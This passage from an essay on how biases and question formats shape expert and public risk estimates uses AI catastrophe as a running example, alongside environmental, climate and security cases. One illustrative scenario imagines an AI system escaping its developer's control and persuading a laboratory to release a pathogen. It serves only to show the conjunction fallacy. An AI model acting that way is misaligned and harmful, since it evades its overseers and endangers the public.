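The researchers list homicide among the most overestimated causes of death, although participants' estimate was less than a third of the true figure. Participants underestimated nearly all common causes, so homicide was overestimated only relative to causes of similar frequency. Emphysema killed slightly more people than homicide, yet participants estimated that it killed about half as many. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the estimate for tornadoes was six times as high. In general, participants overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated those that kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form.

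The researchers attribute this pattern to availability. In two US newspapers, they counted about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. After controlling for the true frequency of each cause of death, people's estimates correlated strongly with newspaper coverage, with partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers may also choose stories that readers already consider important.

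Availability could lead people to underrate or overrate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can remember one, and people who rely on memory tend to underrate disasters they haven't seen. Residents of flood plains, for example, treated recent floods as the upper limit of what could happen. But people can also imagine an event they don't remember, and Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA regretted mentioning the remote danger of escaped organisms after the public debate turned to ever more frightening scenarios. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised a similar worry about AI, saying that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss but that superintelligence isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

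### Imagined outcomes and detailed stories

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to someone who has learned nothing new. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Afterwards, they thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that the effect can reverse. Students who imagined catching a disease with concrete symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. If the same holds for AI, asking people to picture a slow loss of human influence could make it seem less likely to them,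 while asking them to picture an engineered epidemic could make that seem more likely.

A detailed story can also lead to a logical error known as the conjunction fallacy. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

but people often rate the detailed version as more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the first question and 0.47% for the second, although the second event is only one way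 for the first to happen. The invasion presumably made the break in relations easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

An AI scenario could have the same effect. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which implies at least 8.3 million expected deaths. A second expert with the same beliefs reads a story in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, persuades a laboratory to make a pathogen and releases it. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 25% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the story's probability is 0.5%. But if the story inflates the second expert's estimate as much as the invasion inflated the analysts' estimates, the expert will say 3.4%, which implies about 28 million expected deaths.

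Psychologists have reproduced the fallacy many times, though its size depends on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman found that it became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fit each description. A higher estimate after a story isn't always a mistake, because the story may describe a danger the reader had overlooked. Asking for the probability of both the story and the broad event would help to distinguish learning from error. Readers who have learned something should raise their estimate for the broad event too, but it is an error to rate the story as more probable than the broad event.

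Field's survey of 111 AI experts included an experiment in which participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotionally resonant scenario set in the near future. The others were Stuart Russell's summary of the dangers of AI, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

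This design can't isolate the effect of vividness, because the passages also differ in their authors, arguments and subjects. The groups were also small, with at most 28 people each. Comparing two groups' ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated would involve a margin of error of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. That is about a third of the initial gap between safety researchers (1.57) and academics (3.27). Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would narrow the margin somewhat.

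*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses a weaker design, in which 89 people at the Harvard event answered the same questions before and after a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They weren't a sample of experts. No comparison group heard a different talk, so a change in their answers could come from the arguments, the speaker or the wish to agree with him.

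### Naming the parts of a category

Lists can also inflate probabilities. Mechanics who saw an incomplete diagram of why a car won't start underestimated the causes it left out, and Slovic and colleagues found the same in students. Participants gave those causes 39 points out of 100 when the diagram named them, but added only about six points to "other" when it didn't. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

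Doctors make similar mistakes. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians. Half of them divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half received a list with three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" received 69% in total, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" did for the first group.

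Suppose experts divide 100 points between "immediate harms of AI" and "AI catastrophes", and give each 50. A second questionnaire replaces the first item with fraud, biased decisions, deepfakes and "other immediate harms". If experts respond as the doctors did, the immediate harms together will receive 69 points and catastrophes 31. Splitting catastrophes into epidemics, cyberattacks and AI takeover would have the opposite effect. This bias would be in addition to the merging problem in the Delphi study, which would affect the order of concerns even if nobody misjudged anything.

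The effect also depends on which parts the list names. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004) that naming atypical examples could lower people's probability estimates. An AI survey that illustrated "catastrophe" with an obscure or far-fetched scenario might therefore make catastrophes seem less likely than one that gave no examples.

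### Percentages and odds

The answer scale can change people's estimates far more than a story or a list can. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. The first group estimated how many of every 100,000 people affected would die. The second was told how many people were affected and estimated how many had died. The third estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and the fourth was told how many had died and estimated how many had survived. The researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

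| Condition | Death rate | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Mumps | 44 | 114 | 19 | 4 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

For heart attacks, the highest estimate was about 200 times the lowest. The question format also changed how people ranked the risks. People who estimated the death rate thought influenza was nine times as deadly as mumps, while those who estimated the number of deaths thought mumps was 19 times as deadly as influenza.

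The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect for extinction. As part of its 2022 tournament project, it asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails and a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

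The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. A 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths. A 1 in 30 million chance means about 280, or fewer than four a year until 2100. At $10 million per death, the AI-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 equals 89 deaths a year. The same people's answers would therefore rank extinction far above fraud on one scale and well below it on the other.

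The higher and lower figures both have problems. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. On the "1 in X" scale, the examples may have pulled people towards tiny numbers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a further survey without the rarest examples. Several respondents gave extinction the lowest probability still on the list, and they may have meant only "very unlikely" rather than a specific probability.

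Tiny odds are also suspect because people use them too readily. In a follow-up to the causes-of-death study, non-experts judged which of two causes was more common and stated the odds that they were right. Slovic and colleagues report that answers given odds of at least a million to one were right only 90% of the time.

Examples can improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, but it shows that examples of rare events don't always lower estimates. Researchers can test question formats properly on questions like this one because they know the answers. Karger described early results from a few hundred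 people in which some formats produced more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others.

The extinction test changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A better design would give some people the examples with percentages and others the "1 in X" scale without examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers misread the "1 in X" scale, taking 1 in 700 to be a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

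When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute hadn't tried the extinction test on experts or superforecasters. They would probably change their answers less than the public, since many have thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But even a much smaller change than the public's would matter. A 600-fold drop would reduce the LEAP experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 to about 0.003%, well below the 0.03% at which the hypothetical 10,000 deaths a year from existing AI systems would rank first. Question format can affect AI researchers' answers too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), their forecasts differed depending on whether the question fixed the year or the probability, although the two versions were logically equivalent.

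### Whether one worry displaces another

Vividness and format affect how large a risk seems, whereas the distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in three preregistered online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. None of the 10,800 participants were recruited as experts. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 US participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the US.

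Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductory texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

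The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
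| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second study fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study didn't reproduce it. Its result has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way on the ten-point scale, so it is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. Any such distraction is therefore probably small.

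Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and the University of Zurich put that conclusion in a headline, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The ratings support a narrower conclusion, because participants thought immediate harms were more likely and AI more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. People presumably consider extinction worse than biased decisions, so the ten-point scale probably left them too little room to express the difference, as the six-point scale did in Brauner and colleagues' study.

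The experiments also measured the short-term effect of reading five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for a year. Participants could rate every risk highly without giving anything up, but the distraction claim is mostly about situations in which people have to choose.

Climate researchers have studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people who worry more about one danger worry less about others. Elke Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) describes Argentine farmers whose concern about political risks fell as their concern about the climate rose, although the political risks hadn't changed. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. For *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the British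 public before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had declined.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, measured worry and attention separately. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but they didn't worry about it less. The studies covered the public, not experts, and the pandemic wasn't a controlled experiment, but the results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, who measured opinions and not attention. People may stay just as worried about biased algorithms while reading and talking about them less.

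### Research money and legislators' time

In institutions, one concern could displace another even if nobody's opinion changed. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

The events of 2023 offer some evidence, because interest in existential risk rose suddenly that spring. Funders kept supporting work on immediate harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's grants to DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million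 for work on AI's current harms.

Public attention to immediate harms also persisted. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the surge of interest in existential risk than in the months before. A simple statistical model of search data links greater interest in existential risk with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, but for most topics the effect can't be distinguished from zero. The model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

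Governments' agendas were more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms. The summit is the clearest sign of displacement among these examples, but a single meeting is weak evidence of how officials spent the rest of their time.

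None of these records shows what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT's success increased interest in every aspect of AI, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests it drove both investment in AI and concern about existential risk. Funding for immediate harms could therefore have grown while its share of the total shrank. For example, if this funding doubled from $50 million to $100 million while funding for catastrophic risks rose from $50 million to $300 million, its share would fall from half to a quarter. Whether that counts as distraction depends on where the extra $250 million would otherwise have gone.

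No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have tested the distraction claim on AI experts, grant committees or legislators. Field's participants rated their agreement with statements and didn't have to divide money or time. A fairly simple direct test would be to randomly assign grant reviewers to read a briefing on catastrophic risks, on immediate harms or on neither, and then have them divide a fixed budget among real proposals.

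## Expert disputes in environmental policy

For decades, environmental regulators have had to divide a fixed budget between familiar harms and uncertain or distant ones, as grant reviewers would in such a test. Some disputes among the regulators' experts are old enough that the experts' claims can be compared with what happened later.

### The EPA's rankings

In 1986 about 75 managers and specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began comparing 31 problems, from radon in homes to global warming. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes their method. Four work groups each ranked one kind of risk: cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged buildings. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls, and deliberately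 ignored how easily the agency could reduce it, whether people took it voluntarily, and how fairly it was spread.

No problem ranked high on all four lists, and the project did not try to combine them. Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis, also compared the results with the agency's efforts and with national polls.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to the experts | EPA effort | Public concern |
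|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its own experts' estimates. Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributed the mismatch partly to the dozen or so environmental laws the agency had to carry out, which left it little freedom to move money. Morgenstern pointed out that some risks were low because the agency had spent so much on controlling them, so cutting that spending could raise them again. He still suspected extra money would do more good if spent on neglected high risks, but the project had not tested this.

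The data behind the rankings were very uneven. In EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), the cancer work group tied radon in homes for first place with workers' exposure to chemicals. The group had estimates of 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year from radon and about 250 cancers a year from workplace chemicals. The workplace estimate covered only four substances, however, and workers might encounter more than 20,000 others. The group ranked damage to the ozone layer seventh, although projections showed it causing an extra 10,000 deaths a year by 2100. It explained that the projections were very uncertain and that the problem would rank higher if they were right.

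Missing evidence therefore led the group to rank a familiar harm higher and a distant one lower. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that difference if the aim is to compare expected harm. Even a 50% chance that the ozone projection was right would have meant 5,000 expected deaths a year by 2100, as many as the lowest estimate of cancers from radon. The group might have had other reasons for putting current harms first, such as a belief that later generations would find a remedy, but it gave none. It admitted that its ranking "cannot be defended purely on scientific grounds".

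The ecological work group treated the same kind of uncertainty very differently. It put only ozone depletion and global warming in its top category because they affected the whole planet and might be irreversible, even though their effects or timing were uncertain. It also cited the difficulty of controlling them, a factor the project was supposed to leave out. The group warned that when data are scarce, visible issues may "float to the top" of a ranking reached by discussion, though neither ozone depletion nor global warming was very visible in 1987, at least to the public.

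### A second ranking and the polls

Three years later, 39 outside scientists, engineers and managers reviewed the exercise for the EPA's Science Advisory Board. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), objected that the list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people, and that it was organised around the agency's programmes. Habitat loss and species extinction were missing because few laws required the EPA to deal with them. The reviewers added both and ranked them as high ecological risks, along with ozone depletion and climate change. They ranked oil spills among the low ones.

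The reviewers declined to rank the problems one by one and wrote that values "always will — and should" influence such comparisons. They made some of their own values explicit, writing that widespread, long-lasting risks deserved a high place even when data were incomplete, and that spending to reduce them was "a kind of insurance premium". The board also noted that public views of risk reflect concerns about justice that are hard to quantify. The 1987 project had left those concerns out, so its disagreement with the public was partly about which concerns to count.

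Some changes in public opinion followed events more closely than expert assessments. In polls reported in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), the share of Americans who called oil spills a very serious problem rose from 38% in 1988 to 60% in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Experts rated spills low because nature usually recovers from them. Vividness alone doesn't explain the polls, because over the same two years concern also rose about the ozone layer, from 47% to 60%, and the greenhouse effect, from 33% to 48%, and these last two increases brought the public closer to the experts.

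Later evidence supported the ecologists on ozone. By 1991, satellite data showed that the ozone layer over the United States was thinning almost twice as fast as scientists had thought. The EPA then estimated 200,000 extra American deaths from skin cancer over 50 years, 21 times its earlier forecast. That averages 4,000 deaths a year. The 1987 group had ranked toxic air pollutants one place above ozone depletion, with an estimated 2,000 cancer cases a year.

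Most of those deaths will probably never occur, because governments agreed in 1987 to limit ozone-depleting chemicals and later banned nearly all of them. The ozone layer is now recovering. Researchers therefore can't check the forecast by counting deaths, but measurements of the chemicals and the ozone confirmed how the damage happened, which is much better feedback than a successful warning usually produces.

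No one has settled whether the EPA should have moved money from waste sites to indoor air. The answer depends on what each dollar would have achieved, which neither ranking measured. *The role of risk in environmental decision making* describes a later Science Advisory Board project to produce a single list of risks, along with cost-effective ways to reduce them.

### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Fischhoff, developed a method for ranking risks that was designed to show the values involved. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes it. Analysts sort hazards into comparable categories and write a short summary of each in the same format. The summary gives expected deaths and injuries, the most deaths likely in one episode, the delay before harm appears, how well scientists understand the hazard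 and how much people can control their exposure.

Participants first rank the hazards individually. They then state how much weight each attribute of a hazard, such as expected deaths, deserves, and a formula turns the weights into a second ranking. Someone who says that only expected deaths matter, but has ranked a rare disaster above a common accident with more expected deaths, can see the conflict and decide which answer to change. Participants then discuss their rankings in small groups, agree on a group ranking and revise their own.

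The team tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at a fictional middle school, such as lightning, food poisoning and team sports. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, and most participants were satisfied with their group's result. Different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, though agreement was weaker for one set of risks.

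These results are encouraging about values, but they provide little evidence about accuracy, because everyone read the same summaries and accepted the numbers in them. Records of school accidents can supply those numbers, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, experts usually disagree about the number of expected deaths. A summary sheet would have to give a wide range or use one side's estimate.

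### Nordhaus's survey of climate experts

In 1990 another panel of the EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed the agency's reports on climate change. According to *EPA's Draft Reports to Congress on Global Warming* (1990), the panel found that climate change could severely affect some forests and wetlands, but that the United States could adapt at a cost that was small relative to its economy. The panel called the second conclusion "necessarily weak". Severe ecological damage and a small economic cost can both occur, so ecologists and economists may disagree widely about how bad the same forecast is.

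The economist William Nordhaus measured this difference in *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), which reports detailed interviews with 19 natural and social scientists. He asked what share of world output would be lost if the planet warmed by 3°C by 2090, by 6°C by 2175, or by 6°C by 2090. For 3°C by 2090, the median answer was 1.9% and the average was 3.6%, with answers ranging from zero to 21%. For 6°C by 2090, the median was 5.5% and the average was 10.4%, with answers ranging from 0.8% to 62%.

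The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists. Participants also estimated the chance that warming would cut world income by at least a quarter, roughly the scale of the Great Depression. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the median estimate was 0.5%, but the average was 4.8% because a few participants thought the danger was large. A government that used the median would plan for a risk about a tenth as large as it would if it used the average.

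The gap between disciplines has several possible causes. Economists knew that farming, the sector most exposed to the weather, is a small part of rich countries' output, and that people adapt. Natural scientists knew more about what rapid warming could do to ecosystems and ocean currents. One was amazed that anyone could derive economic losses from a single global average temperature. Estimating those losses requires knowing how temperature causes physical change and how physical change affects income, and hardly anyone was expert in both.

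Participants' values also affected their estimates. The survey asked for losses in money, so participants had to decide what a species is worth if nobody sells it. One participant cared about the survival of species only as a source of things like drugs. Those with high estimates tended to attribute more of the damage to losses outside the market.

The survey is good evidence that disciplines can disagree enormously, but it can't show how much of the disagreement came from training. People who worry about nature may be more likely to become ecologists, and those who trust markets to become economists. The survey also had only 19 participants, whom Nordhaus had chosen, so each discipline had just a few representatives.

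Differences in estimates of climate damage can change the recommended policy. Roughgarden and Schneider's *Climate Change Policy* (1999) put a range of damage estimates, including outliers, into Nordhaus's own model of climate and the economy. The original model recommended a carbon tax starting at about $5 a ton, but most of the alternative estimates led to a much higher tax.

Later surveys weakened the idea that economists as a group expect little damage. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, questioned economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. On average, they expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10% of world output, and they put the chance of it costing at least a quarter at more than 20%. The 10% estimate is almost three times the average in Nordhaus's survey, which also included natural scientists.

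These economists had chosen to study climate change, and most of those Nordhaus surveyed had not, so the increase may reflect specialist knowledge, selection or two decades of new research. Howard and Sylvan (2016) used surveys of this kind to set uncertain values in climate models, partly to answer the economist Robert Pindyck's complaint that the models rely too much on their builders' opinions. A larger panel reduces any one modeller's influence, but it can't make up for missing observations. The world hasn't yet warmed by 3°C, so nobody has been able to test the estimates directly.

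### One loss at two discount rates

Experts who agree on the size of a future loss can still disagree about how much to spend now to prevent it. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus objected that the conclusion depended on Stern's discount rate, the yearly rate at which future losses lose weight. Both economists used the formula

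r = δ + ηg

where r is the discount rate and δ is the reduction for a harm simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The table applies their values to a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
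| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Nordhaus's δ and η with Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |

The same loss is worth 53 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Different growth forecasts explain only part of the gap, because the ratio is still about 14 when both rates assume the same growth (last row).

Stern thought it unethical to count people for less because they are born later. He set δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive, and 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Nordhaus wanted a rate close to what investments actually earn. At 5.5%, a fund of $4.7 billion would grow to $1 trillion in 100 years and could compensate the victims of a $1 trillion loss, so spending more than $4.7 billion now to prevent that loss would be wasteful. His argument is strong if someone sets up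 the fund and leaves it untouched for a century, but much weaker if the money is spent or can't replace what is lost. *Reducing Risk* had already rejected discounting for natural resources on similar grounds.

Economists' opinions have since moved closer together. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 specialists and found a median long-term rate of 2%, which more than three quarters considered acceptable. At 2%, the loss is worth $138 billion today, closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. The survey shows that few specialists now accept a rate as high as 5.5% for the distant future, but no observation can settle how much weight future people deserve.

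The formula also assumes that people in the future will be richer. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, Stern complained that many economic models have built-in assumptions about growth and risk that come close to assuming modest damage. If a catastrophe made consumption shrink by 1% a year, even Nordhaus's values would give a discount rate of −0.5%, so a dollar lost in the future would count for more than a dollar lost today. A model that leaves out the worst outcomes therefore understates both how large the losses could be and how much they should matter.

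### Weitzman's argument about tails

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought that the argument over discount rates missed a larger problem in the tail, the improbable, extreme end of the range of outcomes. A simple example shows why the tail can matter so much. Suppose a hazard causes a loss of at least $1 billion, and the chance that the loss exceeds x billion is

P(loss > x) = 1/xᵃ

This is a power law whose tail thins more slowly when a is smaller. The table shows how much each range of losses adds to the expected loss, in billions of dollars.

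| Size of loss | Added if a = 2 | Added if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| All losses, without limit | 2 | Infinite |

When a is 2, a tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, so extreme losses add almost nothing to the expected loss. When a is 1, it is only ten times less likely, so each tenfold range of losses adds as much as the one before and the sum grows without limit. The expected loss is a/(a − 1) for any a above 1 and infinite for any a of 1 or less.

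In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change has a dangerously fat tail because scientists don't know the spread of possible outcomes. If there is a 90% chance that warming follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C and a 10% chance that the standard deviation is 3°C, the chance of exceeding the central forecast by 6°C is 0.2%, compared with one in a billion under the narrow curve alone. When the spread could take any value and researchers have few observations, the combined tail thins about as slowly as a power law. More data make the tail thinner, but they rule out rare extremes most slowly.

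In Weitzman's own model, the expected value of a dollar saved for the future can be infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Nobody can lose more than everything, so the infinity comes from how much more an extra dollar is worth to people who have less left. If η, which sets how fast that value rises, is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. If each further tenfold fall is only 100 times less likely than the last, each one adds the same amount to the expected value. The total is then infinite, and comparing costs and benefits gives no usable answer.

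Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With η at 2, the second condition implies that a society would give up half its income to remove a one-in-a-million chance of its consumption falling to a millionth of the present level, which no society would do. If consumption can't fall below some minimum, or if the tail thins quickly enough, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. Nordhaus also argued that governments could learn about a disaster in time to change policy, which helps only if the damage is slow and reversible.

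Weitzman had already answered an early version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), after Nordhaus circulated it early that year. He didn't want anyone to take the infinity literally. Weitzman (2011) returned to the subject and wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Society can put a limit on the loss, but the limit is a guess, and the result may depend on it. In the power-law example, raising the largest possible loss from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion only about doubles the expected loss when a is 1, but multiplies it by 32 when a is 0.5.

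Nordhaus was right about the theorem's conditions, but Weitzman's practical warning still holds. An analysis that covers only the likely outcomes may leave out most of the expected loss, while one that includes the tail may depend mainly on assumptions nobody can check. In the same 2011 symposium, Pindyck added that a fat tail doesn't automatically justify more spending, because a thin-tailed risk can justify as much once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. The death toll of a catastrophe can't exceed the number of people alive, so the expected toll is finite unless people who might live later also count.

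Weitzman acknowledged that climate change was not the only hazard with this problem. His other examples included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was more worrying than the rest, but admitted that this was little more than intuition. If every such hazard had an infinite expected loss, the calculation could not rank them.

Research has since lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman relied on 22 studies of how much such a doubling would eventually warm the planet. Their upper limits, each with an estimated 5% chance of being exceeded, had a median of 6.4°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range at 2°C to 5°C, after researchers had combined physical theory, recent warming and evidence from ancient climates. Experts therefore narrowed the estimate of an extreme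 outcome before it happened. They still don't know how much damage 5°C of warming would do, or how quickly the probability falls at higher temperatures.

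## Expert disputes in security policy

Climate scientists could narrow their estimates of extreme outcomes because they kept getting new measurements. Specialists who estimate the chance of a nuclear attack or a pandemic that starts in a laboratory have hardly any past cases to learn from, and attackers hide their plans. Some of these specialists' forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

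### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and weapons of mass destruction. The 85 who replied included a former defence secretary, William Cohen, and a former director of the CIA, James Woolsey. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these probabilities:

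| Attack | Within 5 years (median / average) | Within 10 years (median / average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% / 16.4% | 20% / 29.2% |
| Major biological attack | 10% / 19.7% | 20% / 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% / 20.1% | 15% / 30.5% |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% / 27.1% | 40% / 39.8% |

The nuclear question covered an attack by anyone, anywhere in the world, while the other three covered only attacks by terrorists. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll because he had chosen experts whose opinions he valued.

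Individual estimates varied widely around the averages. Four respondents thought a nuclear attack within ten years was certain, and one gave it no chance at all. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that about 12% of the answers on attacks lay between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring range. They suspect that many respondents wrote exactly 50%, a common answer from people who don't know. They also point out that almost everyone answered almost every question, although nobody was an expert on all of them.

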